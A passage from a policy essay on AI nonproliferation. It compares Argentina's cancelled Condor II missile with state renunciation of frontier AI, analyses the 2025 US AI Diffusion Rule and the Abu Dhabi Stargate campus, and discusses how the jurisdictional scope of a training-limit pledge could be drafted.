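Bowen attributes the cancellation largely to the MTCR members' embargo and American diplomatic pressure. Robert Walpole, an American intelligence official who had followed the project, told the Senate in 1999 that these efforts had "worked extremely well". He had an interest in saying so, but the missile depended on foreign parts, which supports his claim.

Lack of money also mattered. The air force chief told American officials in September 1989 that guidance work had stopped for several months because there was no money. Outside pressure had partly caused the shortage by driving away the foreign partners. The shortage also explains only why work stopped, not why the government didn't keep the engines in storage until it had more money.

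The project continued after civilian rule returned in December 1983. President Raúl Alfonsín's government cut military budgets and put the leaders of the dictatorship on trial, but it also approved the deal with Egypt by secret decree in 1985. How quickly Argentina carried out the cancellation depended more on control over the air force than on the return of civilian rule. In May 1991, generals stopped American observers from entering the factory, although Menem had approved the visit. When the former air force chief Ernesto Crespo said that abandoning the missile would make Argentina a "banana republic", Menem had him punished with 30 days of house arrest.

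Busso gives most weight to changes in Argentine and US foreign policy. Menem made relations with the United States the centre of Argentina's diplomacy. After the Cold War ended, the United States began to see missile proliferation as a leading threat, and it linked economic support, military cooperation and technology to the missile's destruction. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 then made a missile with Iraqi connections much harder to defend. The embargo and lack of money probably stopped the Condor II, but Menem's wish for a new relationship with Washington best explains why Argentina gave up what was left of it.

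Opposition continued after the decree. In March 1993, members of Congress from Alfonsín's party supported joining the MTCR but wanted Argentina to keep the fuel plant under international safeguards instead of destroying it. Alfonsín later called the cancellation a "useless, anti-Argentine, and unnecessary gesture". A deputy foreign minister replied that Brazil had its own launcher because it had developed one openly and within the rules.

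### The same engineers, a different rocket

CONAE turned part of Falda del Carmen into a ground station for satellite images, which opened in 1997. Former Condor staff also found civilian work. Twenty engineers, most of whom had worked on the missile, built a small photographic satellite for $1.1 million, and Russia launched it in 1996.

In 1998 the government announced plans for a satellite launcher that would follow MTCR guidelines. An early test rocket, Tronador I, flew in 2007 and 2008. CONAE said the project had started from scratch, but researchers told the newspaper *Perfil* that some of the project's engineers had worked on the Condor. The planned successor, Tronador II, was to put more than 200 kilograms into orbit, and its makers were setting up a pilot plant for the fuel at Falda del Carmen.

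A rocket that can do this could also carry a heavy warhead several hundred kilometres, so Argentina was recovering some of the latent capability it had given up. But this is weak evidence of hedging, because the first Tronador flight came sixteen years after the decree. The rocket also used liquid fuel, which is less convenient for a missile than the Condor's solid fuel, and the American policy of 1993 allowed members to have peaceful launchers. The project is better described as a permitted use, but it would deserve more attention if its engineers returned to solid fuel or the air force took charge.

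### Which AI projects resemble the Condor

Argentina could end the Condor II by decree because one state body ran it and most of the equipment was at one site. The closest AI equivalents are state-backed programmes that rely on imported chips and have not reached the frontier, such as those behind the Emirati Falcon models and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM. Mistral and Cohere would be harder to stop because they are private companies, and a government would probably have to compensate their investors. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus is public, but it has already published its model, so cancelling the project would not undo the release.

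Suppose a state institute with 20,000 H100s agrees to stop frontier AI development. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 145 days. If the institute kept 2,000 for medical research and public services, the same run would take almost four years, though a 10^24 FLOP run would still take only two weeks. The other 18,000 chips would have cost about $560 million at 2025 prices. They have many lawful buyers, unlike missile engines, so the supplier could buy them back or resell them instead of destroying them.

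Other parts of the institute would be harder to convert. Its training code and model weights resemble the Condor's drawings and software, which were among the last things the Americans were waiting for. Any partner could keep a copy. An unfinished model can also be much more useful than an untested missile. The time to cancel an AI project is therefore before its first large training run, and the agreement should also cover its foreign partners.

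The reward for renouncing frontier AI might be easier to arrange. NASA provided Argentina with a service instead of the dangerous technology, launching its satellites without giving it a launcher. This service was delivered, unlike the peaceful nuclear explosions once promised to non-nuclear-weapon states. An AI supplier could similarly run models adapted to a state's language and industries.

Such an offer would suit a government that mainly wanted the benefits of AI better than one that had started its own programme to avoid relying on American or Chinese companies. The officers who designed the Condor II wanted independence from foreign suppliers, but the bargain that ended it left Argentina reliant on foreign rockets. Menem was willing to accept that, but many of the people who had built the missile were not, and they knew where the guidance systems were.

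## The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule: chips in return for conditions

Argentina settled its reward for giving up a missile in separate talks with the United States. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, published terms for AI chips that would have covered almost every country at once. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, limited how many advanced chips each country could buy and listed what companies had to do to get more.

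The Biden administration issued the rule a week before leaving office. On 13 May, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed or tightened that requirement depending on where the buyer was located and headquartered.

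| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | Local companies could generally buy without a licence after certifying how they would use the chips |
| Middle group | All countries not in the other two groups | Licences normally granted up to a national cap |
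| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Licences normally refused |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120. They included India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The bureau chose the 18 allies because their governments had measures to keep chips from adversaries and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served shared interests.

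The restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its branch was located. The French branch of an Indian company could not use the exemption for France, and the bureau would normally refuse applications from a Chinese company's branch in any country.

### What a middle-group state could buy

The bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The cap for each middle-group country was a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap, and later chips stopped counting if they failed or left the country.

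A government could get up to twice as much, about 100,000 H100-equivalents, by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. When the bureau published the rule, its list of governments that had given these assurances was empty.

Local buyers had two main ways to get chips outside the cap. Any buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, if it certified that it had stayed within that limit. A company that met strict security conditions could instead apply to become a "national validated end user" in a particular country. Its allowance there would rise each quarter, from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau set this schedule to keep each company's cluster about a year behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

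India shows how these routes would have added up. The table assumes the usual 40% utilisation.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP using all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders for a year | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Ordinary licences for the whole country | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One nationally validated company in 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days, but only with American permission |

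Judging by the power that OpenAI's chips drew in 2025, 50,000 H100-equivalents need about 56 megawatts, around 1% of the 5 GW of AI data centres planned in India. The cap would therefore have severely limited Indian companies that did not become validated. Even so, India could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP, about one and a half times GPT-5's estimated compute, in two months if it had linked every licensed chip and used them for nothing else.

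A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same chips would take 19 months, compared with three months on 320,000 chips. So the cap would have kept a state well behind the largest developers, but it would not have kept the state below any fixed level of capability, because training methods keep improving.

Small orders could have raised India's total considerably. Thirty unrelated buyers importing 1,700 H100s each would have brought in 51,000 a year, more than the national cap for all three years. The small-order exception would not have covered transfers between them, but the bureau would still have had to notice if they ran the chips as one cluster.

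### Chips in the country but under foreign control

American and allied companies could place far more hardware in middle-group countries than those countries could buy themselves. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a "universal validated end user", and then build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group with a single authorisation. It had to give the bureau 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. The rule also limited where such a company could put its total AI computing power:

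- No more than 25% could be outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group.
- An American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners of AI chips had about 12 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. If each had placed 7% of its share in India, together they would have had about 850,000 there, or 17 times the national cap.

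A government that wanted to train its own model would care a great deal who owned the data centre it used, though an Indian hospital might not. The rule required validated companies to have procedures to prevent the seizure of their chips, presumably including seizure by the host government. The United States was thus more willing to let a country host computing than to let the country control it, and a state bargaining over a renunciation pledge should expect the same preference.

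### What validated companies had to accept

The security conditions were demanding. A validated company had to have no ties to the armed forces and intelligence services of embargoed countries, and show that it no longer depended on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment. An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the company's data centres met the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified data. Server areas could not have windows. Sites needed continuous patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes, and the company had to vet everyone with unescorted access.

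The company also had to report twice a year on the chips at each of its sites and any it had lost, scrapped or resold. It had to keep records for five years and let American auditors inspect its records and sites. Nationally validated companies had to list their customers and explain how they could show that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

An inspector checking a renunciation pledge would want much of the same information. Export licences would show how many chips were delivered, and the company reports would show how many were at declared sites. These figures are two of the main entries in a chip inventory. However, only the United States would have received the reports, and ordinary licence-holders would not have filed them.

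One condition resembled the second half of a renunciation pledge, except that it bound companies instead of governments. Without the bureau's permission, validated companies could not train a closed model with more than 10^26 FLOP outside the United States and the 18 allies, or rent out computing for such a run to a company headquartered outside those countries. Allied companies that bought chips without a licence had to promise the same.

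The training condition had generous exceptions. Companies could run any model for customers and fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25% of its original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that limit was 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, this requirement would have been the world's first export control on model weights. The bureau would normally have refused a licence unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, which meant nearly every frontier model outside China.

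The rule exempted open-weight models because the bureau thought at the time that their benefits outweighed their risks, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since anyone who wanted to misuse one could download a better model.

Under the second exemption, the control would have loosened automatically as open-weight models improved. With the best of them only about three months behind by December 2026, the control would have covered little beyond the newest closed models. A Chinese company could have loosened an American rule by publishing a better model. The exemption may have been sensible for export controls, which achieve little once equivalent weights are freely available. A renunciation pledge with the same exemption would let a state train more capable models each time another country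 published one.

A middle-group developer with ordinary licences that trained a closed model above the threshold would have needed American permission to give the weights to another company in its own country. Oddly, it could have published them worldwide without permission, because the rule exempted open weights.

### How far this was a bargain over restraint

The Diffusion Rule made access to chips depend mostly on security and export conditions. Governments could qualify for a higher cap on chip purchases by protecting the chips, and companies could qualify for a larger allowance by cutting ties with China and accepting audits. No government had to promise not to train a frontier model. The limit came from the cap itself, so the rule was closer to a restriction on sales than to a deal in which governments gave up frontier development in return for chips.

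The United States promised little in return. A buyer within the cap could expect a licence but had no right to one, and no company had to sell it chips. The bureau set allowances only to 2027 and planned to review them every year after that. It issued the rule without negotiating the text with the countries covered, and invited comments until 15 May, the day exporters would have to comply.

A cap has a great advantage over a promise because a state without the chips cannot break it. But it covers only the hardware that the supplier controls. A middle-group country that obtained Chinese or smuggled chips could have trained any model on them, since it had made no commitment not to. A renunciation pledge would cover those chips too, and would give inspectors a reason to look for them.

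The bureau could have made the rule more like a pledge by offering the doubled cap only to governments that promised not to train above 10^26 FLOP. However, doubling the chips would have halved the time a government needed to break that promise, from 58 days to 29. Extra computing in an American company's local data centre would have been a safer reward for Washington but less attractive to a government that feared dependence.

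### The case for the rule and the objections

The US officials who wrote the rule worried that advanced models could help people build chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance. They thought theft was most dangerous for frontier models, because a single stolen copy of a model's weights could spread everywhere. They also thought that delaying the spread of weights and large computing clusters would give developers time to understand each generation of models and devise safeguards.

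The rule's drafters were willing to let other countries use AI. They expected foreign companies to find uses that American ones would miss, and they left access to models over the internet unrestricted. But they wanted the most advanced training to stay in the United States and allied countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) describes the underlying worry that data centres would move to wherever power was cheap and incentives generous, including countries that might not side reliably with Washington.

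Nvidia, which had an interest in selling more chips, immediately attacked the rule as a threat to global innovation and economic growth. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that capped countries would turn to China. That risk was plausible in the long term but small in the short term, because Huawei made too few chips to be a large alternative supplier.

The European objection was harder to answer. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, replied that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies, so a German company could import chips freely but needed American permission to send them on to a Polish one. The United States is committed to defending Poland under the NATO treaty, yet the rule gave Poland the same cap as countries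 with no American alliance.

In any tiered AI agreement that sorts states by name, those just below a cutoff will ask why, and the answer may insult them. With published criteria, they would at least know what to change. The bureau described its criteria for choosing the 18 allies only in general terms and set out no procedure for other states to join them.

### The withdrawal and what followed

The Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries (Steptoe). The bureau promised a replacement but did not say when it would come or what it would contain (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*). On the same day, it issued guidance on preventing chip diversion, on chips used to train AI models, and on Chinese chips (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues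 New Guidance*, 2025).

Bilateral deals came first, beginning that week in the Gulf. Such deals can fit a country's circumstances better than a uniform cap, but the concessions they require are much less predictable, and a state negotiating alone cannot easily tell whether it is conceding more than its neighbour. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, suggested that Washington could ask for concessions unrelated to AI, such as lower tariffs, support at the United Nations or an end to joint military exercises with China.

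In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and software, with federal financing help. The aim is to get other countries to use American AI, so the government has no reason to reward them through the programme for renouncing frontier AI development.

Members of Congress also proposed new chip laws in 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would help anyone trying to keep a chip inventory. The GAIN AI Act would make companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. Neither bill would guarantee a supply of chips to a state that had accepted limits on training.

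The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. It was unclear during that time which parts were still valid, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded it on 19 November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The rescission removed the control on model weights and most of the licence exceptions.

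The same document added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips would end up elsewhere. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department also threatened import restrictions or a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion. Washington is therefore again tying access to a government's conduct, but without the caps and allowances that once let states estimate how many chips they could get.

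### Can a state rely on this supplier?

American policy on chip exports to Malaysia changed three times in 22 months. The United States announced a cap on the country's chip purchases in January 2025, dropped it in May, and imposed a new licence requirement in November 2026. Such changes are common, and some may have been improvements. But a state that, unlike a company waiting for the next rule, had given up training frontier models in exchange for chips would already have lost time it could not recover.

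The withdrawal of the rule in May 2025 loosened the limits on buyers, but it could still have hurt a buyer that had met the rule's conditions. Suppose a middle-group company had spent the spring replacing its Chinese network equipment to qualify for a larger allowance. After the withdrawal, its local competitors would no longer have faced the cap either, so the company would have paid for an advantage it no longer had. A state that accepted a pledge early would run the same risk, which gives it good reason to wait and see what others are offered.

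Chips already delivered give a state some protection if its supplier changes its mind. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that AI chips last three to five years, and they consider the threat of refusing future licences the strongest American tool for enforcing a deal. If a state has 50,000 chips with evenly spread ages and a four-year lifespan, it loses 12,500 a year once deliveries stop. After two years it still has 25,000, enough to keep many public services running and to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 116 days.

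An AI agreement could reduce the risk by exchanging smaller amounts at a time, as Russia and Ukraine did with fuel and warheads. The supplier could deliver chips each quarter after inspectors confirmed that the state was keeping its pledge, and the pledge could lapse if deliveries stopped without a finding that the state had broken it. The Diffusion Rule's rising quarterly allowances partly followed this structure. An act of Congress would also be harder to undo than a rule that one administration can issue and the next can decline to enforce.

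A second supplier would help more, but one is hard to find. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but a promise from Taiwan alone would be worth little, because American export law also covers chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule had given this provision. China is the other possible source, but validated companies had to stop depending on Chinese chips to get more American ones. A state that accepted similar terms in a renunciation pledge would give up both its own programme and its alternative supplier.

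## The Abu Dhabi data-centre campus: whose pledge would cover it

Export rules determine which chips reach a country, but not which government is responsible for what the chips do there. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), an Emirati company is building a data-centre campus for American companies to run. If the UAE renounced frontier training and the United States did not, both governments could claim authority over the campus.

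### Who builds, runs and rents the campus

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the campus on 15 May 2025, two days after the U.S. government announced it was withdrawing the Diffusion Rule. The planned campus would have 5 GW of data centres on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

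The AI company G42 is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. G42 will build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* adds that G42 is paying for the buildings. The partners have published much less about who owns the land and the chips.

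The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and promised stricter checks on who those companies' customers are. An Emirati hospital would therefore normally use the chips through a cloud company.

In early December 2026 Khazna, a G42 company, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was about to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That is 4% of the planned capacity, but judging by the power OpenAI's chips drew in 2025, it could supply about 180,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16 days.

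Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and Reuters reported in September that the government would probably spread the remaining capacity over several sites. Officials were considering building some of it underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the capacity would make it harder to destroy but also harder to inspect.

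### What Washington asked for

In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. In 2024, G42 had already removed equipment made by China's Huawei to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. In February 2026, G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. In April, the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)).

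Washington loosened its controls on 10 July. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the following can receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

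Other companies there still need a licence or a place on the approved list. To keep their status after April, G42 and Core42 must become American companies or get new approval. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cites.

Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, links the new rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also mentions the UAE's military support, and reports that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, say it is unclear what Washington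 got in return.

The UAE gets chips in return for its money and for keeping its distance from China, not for a promise of restraint. None of these conditions limits the size of the models that anyone may train, so an Emirati ministry can import chips without a licence and train whatever it likes on them.

The early discussion of Saudi Arabia's deal also left out restraint. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the first phase, 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips for the state-backed company Humain, was too small to threaten the American lead. But if each chip matches 2.5 H100s, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days. The two writers worried more about a reported plan to let G42 buy the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027. They suggested putting large shipments under American subsidiaries or joint ventures, but warned that this would not settle which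 country had final authority over the AI.

### Two kinds of authority over one building

Suppose the UAE has promised not to train models using more than 10^26 FLOP, or allow others to do so where it has authority, and the United States has promised nothing. OpenAI then wants to train its next model in Abu Dhabi.

A state has territorial jurisdiction over what anyone does on its soil, and nationality jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies wherever they are. An American engineer in Abu Dhabi is therefore subject to both countries' laws, but only Emirati police can enter the data centre on their own country's authority. American officials would need the UAE's consent. Without it, the United States could act only on what it controls at home, such as the company's assets and export licences.

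The UAE would break its pledge if OpenAI trained the model in Abu Dhabi, because the run would take place on Emirati soil. It would not matter that OpenAI is an American company or who owned the chips. American law would allow the run but not require it, so OpenAI could obey both governments by training in Texas. The two laws would conflict only if Washington ordered the company to do something the UAE had forbidden.

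Enforcing the ban could hurt the UAE, however, because Washington could respond by letting G42's approval lapse in April, and G42 would then struggle to get new chips. The UAE might therefore prefer not to look closely at what its tenants were doing. To prevent this, the agreement should bar the United States from punishing a host that enforces its pledge, even if the United States kept the right to train at home.

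The UAE might instead ask to exempt American operators. States sometimes limit their own authority at home. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg treats an Estonian government data centre on its territory as inviolable, much like an embassy. A similar arrangement in Abu Dhabi would satisfy the operators, but the weights of a frontier model would then be in a country that had renounced frontier AI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think a government would find it difficult to nationalise several companies' data centres and combine them, but with 180,000 H100-equivalents at one site, the UAE might not need to combine any.

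International law usually assigns a company to the state where it is registered, not the state its owners come from. The International Court of Justice applied this test in a 1970 case about a Canadian-registered power company with mostly Belgian shareholders. By this test, a subsidiary that OpenAI registered in Abu Dhabi would be Emirati, although the July rule approves it because its parent is American. G42 could become an American company to keep its access to chips. If it did so by registering in the United States, a pledge that covered only Emirati companies would no longer cover G42, the campus's builder, but a pledge that covered Emirati territory would still cover the campus.

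### What earlier treaties would cover

Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections cover peaceful nuclear work on a non-nuclear-weapon state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". This wording defines what inspectors may check, not whom the weapons ban binds. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses almost the same words for a stronger duty, under which states must "prohibit and prevent" the forbidden activities, including those of private companies.

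Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more specific. Each member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty bans, and must not allow it in any place the member controls. It must also extend its criminal law to its citizens abroad. Article I of MIRI's draft is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, since it would require each party to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction.

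The table applies each wording to a state that has renounced frontier training.

| Wording | Foreign subsidiary of a local company | Local customer renting chips abroad | Researcher who emigrates | Run split between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III | Only if the state controls the work | Only if the state controls the work | Not covered | Local part only |
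| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Unclear | Covered if directing a run from home counts as development | Unclear | Local part only |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Company not covered, but the state's citizens working there are | Covered on the same condition | Covered while still a citizen | Local part, and citizens' work elsewhere |
| MIRI draft, Article I | Depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction" | Covered on the same condition | Unclear | Whole run, if read with the draft's definition of a cluster |

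Review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention have urged members, where their constitutions allow it, to apply their laws to citizens and companies abroad. This helps with the unclear cases, but members are not obliged to do it.

Criminal law that applies to citizens abroad works for chemical weapons because almost every country bans them. Under a one-sided AI pledge, such a law would make an Emirati engineer at OpenAI's San Francisco office a criminal in the UAE for doing a job that is legal in California. The United States would have no reason to help prosecute, and the engineer could eventually change citizenship.

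With cloud computing, a pledging state can have foreign customers training models in its data centres and local customers training models abroad. The older treaties did not have to cover this because nobody could make nerve gas remotely in a rented factory. An AI pledge would have to state whether training counts as happening where the chips are, where the customer is, or both.

A developer could also split a training run across countries. If sites in four countries each did a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus could finish its share in four days, and no single site would exceed the threshold. The pledge would therefore have to apply the threshold to the whole run and forbid a state from hosting any part of it. Inspectors in Abu Dhabi would see only their quarter, so they would need records from the other three countries.

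### How far American and Chinese rules already reach

The United States already regulates some of what Americans do abroad. Its controls on "US persons" apply to citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the country. Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the work involves no American product. A separately registered foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but the Americans who work for it are.

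American chip rules also apply to Chinese companies abroad. The July rule notes that Washington enforces its licence requirement for advanced chips against companies headquartered in China "wherever located". But a company that rents computing power never receives a chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

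In 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had recommended a narrower rule that would have stopped Chinese customers from using exported chips remotely to train advanced models or for military and intelligence work. They would have allowed other uses because the United States benefits if Chinese companies depend on foreign cloud services. For a renunciation pledge, a limit on training is more useful than a limit on nationality because the training limit would also apply to American customers.

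China's proposed controls apply to technology instead of chips. On 16 October China published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt. A Chinese company could therefore need permission to install a restricted model in Abu Dhabi, but not to offer Emirati customers online access to it from Shanghai.

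Neither government is trying to limit frontier training by its own companies at home, but a pledging state could use similar laws to stop its companies from moving forbidden work abroad. It would have trouble finding leverage, since few states control anything that foreign data centres need as badly as they need American chips.

### If a Chinese laboratory trained in Malaysia

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean operator. The chips are equivalent to 50,000 H100s, and the laboratory uses them to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

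Today, the clearest possible offence would be a breach of American export law, and Washington would probably look first at the operator and the chip supplier. If China's draft became law, the laboratory might also need Beijing's permission to move a restricted model to Malaysia, but not because of the size of the training run.

If the states involved had made renunciation pledges, the general law of state responsibility would matter. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does unless it directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the company's conduct as its own. But a state that has promised to prevent something is responsible if it fails to try.

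Malaysia would therefore breach a territorial pledge if it could reasonably have discovered the run and did nothing. If China's pledge covered its companies abroad, China would have had to forbid the run and punish the laboratory, even though Chinese police could not enter the building. Singapore would have a similar duty towards the operator. The American chips would make the United States responsible only if it had also promised not to assist frontier training elsewhere.

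With four governments involved, each could argue that another was better placed to act. The agreement should give the first duty to Malaysia, because it can send inspectors and cut off the power. It should also require the operator to identify large customers and China to hand over the laboratory's records. Otherwise, Malaysia might know that 50,000 chips were in use but not who was using them or for what.

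This case would matter most if the United States and China had both stopped frontier development at home. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries did not enforce their halt worldwide, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. But an American or Chinese laboratory that could rent chips abroad might lose no time.

### How to write the pledge

A state could define the reach of its pledge in several ways. The table uses the UAE as an example.

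| What the pledge covers | What it would stop | What it would miss | Conflict of laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training on Emirati territory | OpenAI training in Abu Dhabi | G42 training in the United States | The UAE forbids what the company's home state allows |
| Emirati citizens and registered companies, anywhere | G42 training in the United States | OpenAI's American parent training in Abu Dhabi | Legal work in California becomes a crime in the UAE |
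| Foreign companies that Emiratis control | A G42 subsidiary training in France | Companies with no controlling owner | Two states claim the same company |
| Chips from a supplier that enforces the pledge | Most large runs on American chips | Runs on Chinese or smuggled chips | The supplier's law overrides the host's |

Other governments may resist foreign rules that apply in their territory. Since 1996 the European Union has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and China adopted similar rules in 2021. If France did the same to protect jobs at a G42 subsidiary, the subsidiary would have to break either French or Emirati law.

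Relying on the United States, as the chip supplier, to enforce the pledge avoids some of these problems, because it can already cut off future chips almost anywhere. But the United States would then be responsible for enforcing everyone else's pledge without having renounced anything itself. It could also overlook training by its own companies in Abu Dhabi while punishing G42 for the same work.

A one-sided pledge should first cover the state's own territory, where it can physically stop a training run. It should also cover companies that the state or its citizens control. Otherwise, the UAE could keep its promise at home while paying for frontier training in the American data centres it has agreed to invest in. The pledge would sensibly leave out ordinary employees who move abroad, since the leading states would not help to prosecute them. Under a universal pledge, every state would ban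 the same work, so the chemical treaty's rule on citizens would be much easier to apply.

The UAE would also need the right to enforce the pledge against its tenants. Khazna is already preparing the next phase of the campus, and it would be easier to write a training limit into the contracts for that phase than to impose one on buildings that OpenAI and Oracle were already running.
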